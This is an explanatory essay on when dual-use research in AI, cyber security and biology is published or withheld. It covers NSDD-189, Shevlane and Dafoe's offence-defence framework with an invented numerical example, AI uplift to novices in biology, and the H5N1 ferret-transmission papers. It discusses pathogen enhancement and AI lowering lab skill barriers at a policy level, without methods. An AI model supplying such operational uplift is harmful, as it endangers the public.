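# Secrecy, security and scientific openness in AI, cyber and the life sciences

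## Why science is open and why some research is kept secret

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a computer scientist might find a flaw in the software a hospital uses for patient records. The software's maker needs the details to fix the flaw, as do other firms whose code may contain the same mistake, but a criminal could use them to lock the hospital out of its files. Biologists who study how a virus spreads and engineers who train artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes face the same choice about what to disclose and to whom. Most scientists never face this choice, because their profession expects them to publish.

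### What openness does for science

The best-known account of that expectation is *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton inferred four rules from what scientists wrote about their work and from what made them indignant. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness restrains them from bending their work to private ends, and organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence. He called the remaining rule "communism", meaning common ownership rather than the political doctrine. He argued that discoveries belong to the whole community because they grow out of collaboration between past and present researchers, and that "secrecy is the antithesis of this norm; full and open communication its enactment."

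Merton argued that the only property scientists keep in their discoveries is recognition, which depends on publishing. Self-interest therefore gives them a reason to follow the norm of sharing their findings. It also leads to disputes over who came first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. Merton contrasts this with Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired his talent but disapproved of him, and Aldous Huxley thought such a man "selfish and anti-social". A researcher who withholds a dangerous result today similarly loses credit, however good the motive.

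Openness also lets others check the work. Merton attributed scientists' honesty less to their character than to their colleagues' ability to verify what they report. His belief that fraud was almost absent from science now looks wrong, but he was right about the value of checking, since nobody can catch an error in a result that nobody else may see. Forty years later, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the work of a panel of American scientists, executives and former officials, described further benefits. Researchers who read each other's work build on the newest ideas and borrow methods from distant fields. The panel's favourite example was the transistor. Its inventors' knowledge circulated freely in the early 1950s, and the American electronics and computer industries used it to grow rapidly, although one success cannot show what would have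 happened under a more secretive policy. The panel also argued that voters cannot hold a government to account for matters they know nothing about.

Merton's essay describes what scientists approve of and does not measure how often they live up to it. He saw two forces working against the norm, commerce and nationalism. He hardly mentions the possibility that a published discovery might itself do damage, except in a footnote he added later, where he remarks that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the consequences of their work.

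### Four reasons for secrecy

People may have any of four motives for keeping research secret, though they often speak of it as a matter of security. Each motive implies a different list of people to keep out.

Secrecy meant to prevent misuse aims to keep a capability from anyone who would do harm with it, at home or abroad, but it allows telling a foreign health ministry that could prepare for the danger. If the aim is national advantage, officials may withhold the details from that ministry while sharing them with a domestic arms manufacturer. Concern for national advantage was behind most American secrecy about science in the Cold War.

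Companies keep some research secret to keep out competitors. Merton thought this incompatible with the common ownership of scientific knowledge, and he quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". To get a patent, however, an inventor must publish the method, and in return gets control over its use. Some scientists, including Einstein, took out patents to keep their work available to everyone.

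Institutions also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment. A laboratory may hide an accident, a company may hide a flaw in its product, and an agency may hide a failed programme. They are often hiding these things from the people they answer to, so of all the motives for secrecy, this one damages accountability most directly and is the hardest to justify.

One decision can serve several of these purposes. A company that withholds an AI model because criminals might abuse it also keeps the model from its rivals, and its managers may care about both. A rough test of motive is whom those withholding research will tell in confidence. If they are worried about misuse, they should be able to show the evidence to some regulator, independent laboratory or affected firm under safeguards. Refusing to show anyone suggests that commercial interest or embarrassment plays a part, but doesn't prove it, because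 each additional reader could leak the information.

### Between full publication and silence

A researcher can release a finding in pieces, and different people can use different pieces.

| What the researcher releases | What it adds | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract or announcement | The fact that something is possible, and roughly what it is | Officials who need a warning; experts able to find the rest themselves |
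| Full paper | The method and the evidence | Specialists who want to check, repeat or extend the work |
| Code | A procedure that already runs | Programmers who could not rebuild it from the paper |
| Data | The raw material behind the result | Analysts who want to test the conclusions, and developers who train new models |
| Model weights | The trained AI model itself, as a file of numerical parameters | Engineers with enough computing power to run and alter it |
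| Usable tool | A finished product with a simple interface | People with little expertise of their own |

The order is approximate. A dataset may be more dangerous than the code that processes it, and many projects have no model to release. But more people can usually act on the releases nearer the bottom of the table. An unskilled attacker depends almost entirely on the finished tool, while a skilled one gains little from it because they could have worked from the paper. Among defenders, the maintainer of a faulty program needs the full technical detail, but its users only need to be told to install the update.

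Even an abstract can reveal more than its author intends. The National Academies panel argued that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. The bombing of Hiroshima showed physicists everywhere that an atomic bomb worked, and they could use existing theory to make informed guesses about its nature. But a full paper can contain less usable information than it appears to. The panel distinguished scientific results from know-how, the practical "recipe" for turning a principle into a product, and observed that people rarely pass on know-how in writing or in a short conversation. Learning it takes long, hands-on work beside someone who has it. Later writers call this kind of practical skill tacit knowledge.

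Researchers can also choose when to release their work and to whom. In coordinated disclosure, they first report a flaw to those who can fix it, then tell the public after a fix or a deadline. In a staged release, they publish a system in steps, starting with weaker versions, while watching for misuse. In managed access, they give a tool, model or dataset only to vetted users or allow its use only under supervision. Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a tool that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download and run.

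The case for withholding research depends largely on counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker or defender would get the knowledge even if the researcher did not publish it. Withholding something an attacker already knows protects nobody and leaves defenders uninformed. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe built a framework for publication decisions that compares how much attackers and defenders would each gain from publication.

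### The American rule for basic research

In the early 1980s, the United States had to turn these considerations into a rule. Reagan administration officials believed that American science was helping the Soviet Union build up its military, and they called for tighter controls that would cover journal papers and conversations between scientists. Universities feared that such controls would harm their research. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, saw a conflict between scientists' wish to publish and the government's need to keep certain information from adversaries.

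In March 1982 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, agreed with the Defense Department to set up a panel on the question. Its chairman, Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, later quoted Inman's remark in *What price security?* (Corson, 1983). The Academies chose 19 members, including another former director of the National Security Agency and a former head of research at the Pentagon. Intelligence officers gave the panel three secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearance attended two more.

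The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology and that a significant part of it had damaged American security. But the agencies that briefed the panel presented no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The serious losses came through espionage, illegal trade, legal purchases of equipment, and buyers in other countries who passed goods on. Outsiders cannot inspect the classified evidence behind this finding, but it is still credible because the agencies had good reason to present an example if they had one.

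The panel therefore argued for "security by accomplishment" over security through secrecy. It reasoned that American industry and the American military could turn new ideas into working equipment faster than their Soviet counterparts, so the United States would stay ahead even if both sides read the same journals. Controls would slow that process and drive good researchers out of the fields that mattered most to defence. They would also close only one of many channels through which technology spread, because the United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology.

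The Corson report's argument for openness is strong on national advantage but much weaker on preventing misuse. A criminal or terrorist does not have to outpace American industry, and may need to succeed only once. Anyone who cites the report in favour of publishing a dangerous result therefore needs a separate argument about misuse.

The panel wanted no limits on the vast majority of university research, and classification in rare cases. It also described a few "gray areas" in which lighter controls might make sense. A technology had to meet four conditions to fall into one:

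- It was developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

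Part of microelectronics qualified as a gray area. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies made in the laboratory, did not, because the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. In a gray area, the government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project it funded. It could also ask for 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but could not order changes.

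President Reagan set US policy on the openness of fundamental research on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. Its central policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies must use classification. An agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards the money, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

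Reagan thus adopted most of the Corson panel's reasoning but left out its gray areas. The resulting rule is easy to understand, and scientists usually know before they begin whether their work will be restricted. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described relief in the universities but also warned of a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since Congress can pass whatever statutes it likes. The directive also leaves a large gap in coverage, because it applies only to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition separates fundamental from proprietary research. A company that trains an AI model with its own money falls outside it.

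The law firm Mayer Brown described the directive as "still-current" in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026). Export regulations continue to follow it. Researchers can generally share technology that arises from fundamental research without a licence, even with colleagues from countries of concern, if they intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons.

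The government has nonetheless added controls on research partners and funding around the rule. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 led funding agencies to demand fuller disclosure of foreign ties. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a plan to bar its funds from research with organisations that defence and other agencies have flagged as security risks, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter. The following month, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) stated that American research "remains open" and, in the same passage, proposed to prohibit fundamental research funding to high-risk entities. It also proposed automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. On the day of the strategy's release, the Pentagon announced that it had called on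 30 universities and other academic institutions to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). By October some were cutting those ties, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

These measures revive something like the gray area, but on different grounds. The Corson panel would have limited foreign participation only where the technology met the four conditions. A ban based on a list of suspect organisations depends on who the partner is, so it can cover a joint paper in pure mathematics as well as one on missile guidance. The directive does not settle whether such a ban restricts the "conduct" of research and so needs a statute behind it.

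The kind of evidence has changed too. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, summarised a House committee's count of roughly 1,400 publications over two years that acknowledged both Pentagon funding and collaboration with Chinese organisations. More than 700 involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. COGR noted that others had questioned the accuracy of the data. Even an exact count would show only contact between researchers, which is weaker evidence than the documented losses the 1982 panel asked for. These concerns are also all about national advantage, and checks on foreign partners would not catch a wholly American project that taught the public how to make something dangerous.

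### Converging technologies

The Corson panel assessed one field at a time and found that part of microelectronics needed watching but antibodies did not. That approach works less well for converging technologies, which are fields such as AI, computing and biotechnology that increasingly depend on one another, so that an advance in one changes the risks in another. The White House strategy acknowledges that technologies "converge" in ways that carry both economic promise and security risk.

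Microbiologists publish their methods, and much of the protection against misuse comes from how hard those methods are to carry out. A reader without training will fail in the laboratory and will not know why. Biologists' safety rules therefore focus on dangerous organisms, laboratories and particular experiments, and do not restrict most of the general literature.

Now a team of computer scientists trains a general-purpose AI model on a vast body of text that includes those papers, textbooks and laboratory manuals. They release it following the customs of their field, where sharing software is normal and security reviews look for risks such as help with hacking. An untrained user describes a failed experiment to the model, and it explains the likely mistake, as a supervisor would have done. Nobody has published a new biological result, so no biosafety committee has had anything to review,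 and the computer scientists have followed their own field's rules. Yet more people can now use papers that were safe to publish because few people could use them.

A custom developed for software has failed here in biology, and it has weakened an assumption behind biologists' own rules. The extent of the failure depends on how much of a supervisor's skill a machine can put into words. Some of that skill is manual and cannot be conveyed that way. Advice on what went wrong and what to try next is easier to explain, and is a large part of what a novice lacks.

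Specialists are not well placed to see such chains coming. In *Securing converged technologies*, a 2025 study for the British government, Dwyer and Brough asked 20 experts, most of them from cyber security, which combinations of technologies would matter over the next 10 to 15 years. The experts were comfortable naming single technologies and could name some pairs, such as AI and biotechnology, but none named a combination of three or more. They also relied heavily on existing NATO and European Union lists. The sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts, so the findings cannot be generalised to all experts, but they are consistent with the concern that specialists watch for risks only in their own fields. Eleonore Pauwels raised a similar concern about converging technologies in a 2019 report for the United Nations University.

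Dwyer and Brough reported that their experts supported a standing, multidisciplinary task force. The experts also wanted it to concentrate on technologies close to deployment, because many security effects become clear only then. But scientists usually decide whether to publish a method, and engineers whether to release a model's weights, years before that stage, when there is the least evidence about misuse.

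## How to weigh publication against secrecy

Researchers who have to decide that early can at least ask whether publication would help people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed the considerations that bear on the answer. They wrote after OpenAI had held back its text-generating model GPT-2, when AI researchers on both sides of the dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security. In that field, people often have good reason to think that publishing a flaw improves security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this holds for other kinds of knowledge.

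The term "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend with a technology, such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to pieces of knowledge. They considered only deliberate misuse, although they thought similar reasoning would work for accidents caused by careless users.

### What an attacker gains

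Even without publication, attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers. The likelihood of this counterfactual possession depends on how many people have the relevant expertise. Many people can find flaws in software, while perhaps only a handful of scientists could make a particular discovery in physics. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attacker alone. A government running a disinformation campaign may employ people who could build their own text generator, but publication could still help the many wrongdoers who have far less talent and computing power.

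An attacker must also be able to use the result, which means noticing the paper, understanding it and having the resources to act on it. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without equipment, money and tacit knowledge.

Even defensive work can help an attacker. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to learn how to detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, at least until they trained the detector on many such articles. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Offensive knowledge does not always help defenders. Knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge, for instance, does not help anyone build a better bunker.

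Publication therefore most helps moderately skilled attackers, those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Less capable attackers cannot use it, and more capable ones would have found it themselves.

The zone is wider for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If only the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If a release includes a working program that exploits a software flaw, the zone extends down to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who run code that other people wrote. A trained AI model is especially useful to people who could not afford to train one.

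### What a defender gains

Defenders may also know about the problem already. A large program can contain many hidden flaws, so reporting one is valuable to the people who maintain it. But a warning adds little when a technology has a single obvious misuse.

If the warning tells defenders something new, its value depends on how many people will work on a solution and whether one exists. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Some viruses are harder to counter. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote, despite long study. Publishing how to make such a pathogen would give defenders little they could use.

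A solution also has to reach the people at risk. A company can correct its own website at once, and many programs update themselves over the internet, but owners have to change locks building by building. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and wrote that the only completely effective remedy was to stop using such systems. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of his own field.

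Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often resemble the lock problem, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no one can patch that habit. Software might detect the fake, but this could require monitoring calls, paying for a great deal of computing and flagging innocent conversations. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than with software flaws. They argued from examples and did not try to measure the fraction.

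They also advised researchers to assess a whole line of work, since a harmless paper can lead to a harmful one. Research on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

### A worked example

The example below is invented, and its numbers do not come from any real case. Let *q* be an attacker's chance of success if the researcher withholds the result. Let *p* be the chance if the researcher publishes it, before anyone has built a defence. Let *d* be the share of the harm that defenders avert because publication allowed them to prepare. Publishing is safer when

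(1 − *d*)*p* < *q*.

The attacker's chance of getting the knowledge without the publication largely determines *q*. How complete the publication is and how well the attacker can use it determine *p*. Everything on the defenders' side goes into *d*.

Suppose the result is a software flaw that many hackers could find and the maker can patch, with *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8. Publication leaves the attacker with a chance of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 under secrecy, so the researcher should publish. Now suppose the result is a danger that few attackers would discover and that has no ready defence, with *q* = 0.05, *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1. Publication leaves a chance of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, more than five times the 0.05 under secrecy.

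The table shows how the attacker's chance after publication changes with the strength of the defence.

| Share of harm averted (*d*) | Software flaw (0.50 if withheld) | Danger few would discover (0.05 if withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Rearranging the inequality shows that publishing is safer when *d* is greater than 1 − *q*/*p*. For the software flaw, this means defenders must avert more than about 44% of the harm. For the other danger, the threshold is about 83%, so a defence that averts 80% falls slightly short. A researcher may be able to tell whether a patch is possible, but will rarely know years in advance whether a future defence would avert 80% of the harm or 90%.

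The Goldilocks zone also appears in the arithmetic. An expert whose chance of success is 0.9 with or without the paper gains nothing from it, so any defensive benefit favours publishing. An attacker whose chance rises from 0.05 to 0.9 is in the middle of the zone, and defenders would have to avert more than 94% of the harm to make publication safe. Because attackers vary, *p* and *q* have to be averages over everyone who might try.

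### When someone else will publish anyway

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to what is already published. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should leave both arguments out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each would withhold it if the others did. Each expects another to publish and decides that its own restraint is pointless, so all five publish. A shared rule against publishing would have kept the result from attackers.

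The invented example supports their advice up to a point. Let *r* be the chance that another group publishes the same result with the same consequences. If the researcher withholds it, the attacker's chance is now *r*(1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *r*)*q*. The extra risk from publishing is therefore

(1 − *r*)[(1 − *d*)*p* − *q*].

As a rival becomes more likely to publish (as *r* rises), the extra risk from publishing gets smaller, but a harmful publication never becomes a protective one. With *r* = 0.8, publishing the danger that has no ready defence raises the attacker's chance from 0.226 to 0.27, rather than from 0.05 to 0.27 as before. The harm may become small enough for the researcher's other reasons for publishing to outweigh it. One of those reasons is credit, which gives researchers a motive to overestimate *r*.

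The advice works less well if the rival would publish carelessly. Suppose the rival would give defenders no help, leaving the attacker's chance at 0.3, while the researcher could include guidance that halves that chance to 0.15. With *r* = 0.8, staying silent leaves an average chance of 0.25, so publishing first is safer. A researcher who ignored the rival would compare 0.15 with 0.05 and stay silent. The rival might also be a criminal group, or a laboratory that would not follow any rule the field adopted.

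Ignoring published work is harder to justify than ignoring a rival's future paper, which is only a forecast. Attackers can already read published work, so it should count towards *q*. But a series of papers, each adding only a little to the last, could together give attackers something serious. Assessing the whole line of research, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend elsewhere, addresses that danger while still counting the earlier papers.

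Researchers can reasonably ignore their rivals when deciding what kinds of result their field should publish. But if they have firm evidence that a particular result is about to come out, they should use that evidence to decide how quickly to warn defenders.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality compares publishing to everyone with telling nobody, but a researcher could also warn the software's maker privately. If the maker can build the same patch from a private report, the attacker's chance falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, compared with 0.18 after publication. This is the reason for coordinated disclosure, which works less well when there are too many defenders to tell in confidence or when the researcher does not know who they are.

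A single value of *d* also leaves out when, and whether, each person is protected. Attackers have the full 0.9 chance in the days between publication and the patch, and people who never install the patch remain exposed.

The size of the harm does not appear in the inequality because it is the same on both sides, but it still affects how much a mistake matters. An extra 0.22 chance of a successful attack is far worse if the attack starts an epidemic than if it defaces a website. Publication may also encourage more people to attempt an attack, or make a successful one more harmful.

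Finally, publication is harder to reverse than secrecy. This is a reason to wait when the estimates are very uncertain, unless attackers are already using the knowledge.

### What closure costs

Shevlane and Dafoe presented their framework as one input to a decision because it leaves out the non-security benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Those benefits are hard to measure because researchers tend to treat important work differently from unimportant work, so economists have looked for cases in which a policy change suddenly closed or opened part of a field.

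One such change came in July 1940, when Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An order also suspended the patent application. Applicants had no right of appeal, and after 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. Officials issued more than 11,000 orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. On 30 November 1945, they lifted nearly all the remaining orders. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were still in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

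Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 8,475 of the secret applications through the archives. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison of secret patents with others would have been misleading. Because of the mass release, however, inventions from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years, but those from 1945 for only months. Gross compared each group with other patents of the same type and year. As a further check, he looked at 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to make secret.

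He used later citations to measure how much other inventors built on a patent. Among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. He found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not restricted, or among government contractors, who could ask for permission to share their secret inventions with military suppliers. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have caused a "lost generation" of follow-on work but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently.

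Firms with a larger share of their wartime patents under secrecy were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

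The orders did keep the inventions out of public view. Gross found that new technical words from secret patents, such as "radar", became markedly more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This does not show that the enemy was unaware of the inventions. The government was also classifying other information at the time, so the orders may not be the only reason the inventions stayed out of public view.

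His estimates of the harm also have limits. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The orders also took away patent rights, so the changes in firms' behaviour may partly reflect that loss rather than secrecy itself. He could not establish the total harm to American invention, because the technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

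In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) studied what happened when restricted research tools became easier to access. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics who wanted the mice needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

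Scientists normally publish an article when they create a new strain of mouse, and later users cite it. Murray and her colleagues collected the articles for 2,171 strains, of which 28 came from the Cre-lox technique and 102 from Onco. They measured how citations to the Cre-lox and Onco articles changed after the agreements, relative to citations to the articles for the other 2,041 strains, which the agreements did not affect.

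Annual citations rose by 30%, with an increase of 22% in the first three years measured and 43% after that. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited the strain before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of keywords new to research on a strain rose by 26%, which suggests that people were using the mice for new kinds of work. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues added that easier access had not reduced the creation of new engineered mice, as it might have if inventors needed tight control to make the effort worthwhile.

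Only 130 strains became easier to get, so estimates for particular years are imprecise. The team found no sign that citations were already rising before the agreements, which makes it more likely that the agreements caused the change. Scientists could read about the mice all along, and the agreements reduced the cost and trouble of using them, so the study is a better guide to managed access than to full secrecy. A quick identity check is much less demanding than DuPont's terms and should deter fewer people. But established users can put up with paperwork more easily than outsiders with speculative ideas, and the organisation that controls access will not know which outsiders never applied.

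### When openness protects

Secrecy can also weaken security by excluding outsiders who might have found a defence. This is the strongest general security argument for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the legal scholar Peter Swire developed it by comparing open-source software, whose code anyone may read, with military defences. Attackers can probe software repeatedly, so its flaws are hard to hide, and publishing the code lets many programmers find and repair them. An army that published a map of its minefields would learn little from outsiders and would show the enemy how to avoid the mines.

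Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel reached a similar conclusion about information that might help terrorists, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. They found that the effect of disclosure depends on whether terrorists probably know the information already and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix more weaknesses. Publishing a weakness therefore protects people only if someone has the means and the motive to fix it, and otherwise helps only attackers.

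Publication can also alert policymakers to a risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models let people with limited biology training match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. The researchers acknowledged that the finding might draw the wrong people's attention. They published it because hiding it would have left officials unaware of a fast-changing risk and made it harder to design access controls. They left out any operational detail, so officials could learn how much the models help without attackers gaining much from the paper.

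Secrecy can itself harm safety. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that too much secrecy can obstruct preparation for epidemics and independent research on safety. If a company alone decides which of its results are too dangerous to share, outsiders cannot check whether it has overlooked a risk or exaggerated one.

### How automation changes the balance in biology

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI may remove the protection biology gets from the difficulty of its methods. They consider "AI scientists", systems that form hypotheses and plan and run experiments with little supervision. If connected to automated laboratories, such systems could let an untrusted user do without years of training and hands-on skill. They call the resulting dual-use problem "fundamentally asymmetric"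 and conclude that for some biological risks the balance may no longer favour openness. They acknowledge the counterarguments that restrictions concentrate power and that wide access may speed up the search for countermeasures, and they propose supervised access for vetted users doing sensitive work.

Their paper's discussion of drug development also gives a reason to expect the asymmetry. An AI system can propose a new medicine quickly, but automation does little to speed up testing, which needs human volunteers and can take a decade. Attackers don't need volunteers or a regulator's approval, so faster design could help them sooner than it helps patients. Some defences, such as better air filtration, don't need clinical trials, but people still have to pay for and install them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage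 in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

How far AI can replace practical skill is still disputed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, lists non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers, but also cites an analysis arguing that such barriers are overstated. It describes a robotic system that grew and maintained cell cultures about as well as people do by hand. That is routine laboratory work, so the system's success does not show that a novice could complete a long and unfamiliar project. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite evaluations in which general-purpose chatbots added only marginally to the risk from an ordinary internet search. But those evaluations date from 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 results on novices suggest that the models now help considerably more, at least with work done on a computer.

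In the invented example, automation would raise *p* because more people could act on a published method. If *p* for the danger without a ready defence rose from 0.3 to 0.6, defenders would have to avert about 92% of the harm, up from 83%, before publishing became the safer choice. But a capable AI system might also work out the method from older literature, which would raise *q*. If *q* rose to 0.3 while *p* stayed at 0.6, the break-even point would fall to 50%. AI therefore strengthens the case for withholding a biological result if it mainly helps people carry out published methods, and weakens it if it can work out the methods itself.

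## Bird flu experiments and the rules on risky pathogen research

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. Officials hoped to warn the world about a danger without explaining how to create it, and to send the details privately to people who needed them. They gave up the plan within four months. Since then, American policy has dealt mainly with which experiments the government will pay for, and much less with what scientists may publish.

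### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. About 60% of those known to have caught it had died, according to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), but the true death rate could be lower because doctors may miss mild cases. People caught the virus mostly from birds and hardly ever from one another, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

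Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) looked for the answer. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed cases involve properties that make the organism more dangerous.

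Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, a study of the controversy. Another study, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

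The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts that could only give advice, to read both manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the recommendation to the authors and editors.

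The board's members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January 2012. They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. They argued that governments could start preparing once they knew H5N1 could adapt to mammals, without the detailed methods that someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would need. The members compared their position to that of physicists in the 1940s and of biologists who paused some early genetic engineering in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules.

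On 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. They defended the research as safe and important but wanted to allow time for international discussion. The pause eventually lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), a history by a RAND policy researcher.

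The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They decided that the details would help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and might help with vaccines, and they agreed that redaction was unworkable for these papers. Most preferred full publication, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety. Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, did not support full publication, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

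The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. The members considered revised versions of both papers, saw unpublished data on the virus in nature and heard a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The 12 concluded that the revised papers did not give enough information for anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They thought the details could improve monitoring of birds and other animals and help officials choose vaccine strains. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information that protected public health, and would cooperate less.

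The six in the minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone cause harm. They also doubted its benefit, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in a laboratory, and health workers who watched for Fouchier's changes could overlook more important ones. Even if Fouchier's changes did appear in nature, they thought existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the majority thought publication would raise an attacker's chance of success only slightly and would avert a useful share of the harm, and the minority disagreed on both points.

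The Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop Fouchier's paper, whereas the American board could only make requests. Dutch officials treated the manuscript as an export of sensitive technology under European rules against the spread of weapons, and told him to get a licence before sending the revised version to *Science*. He argued that the rules exempted basic research but applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

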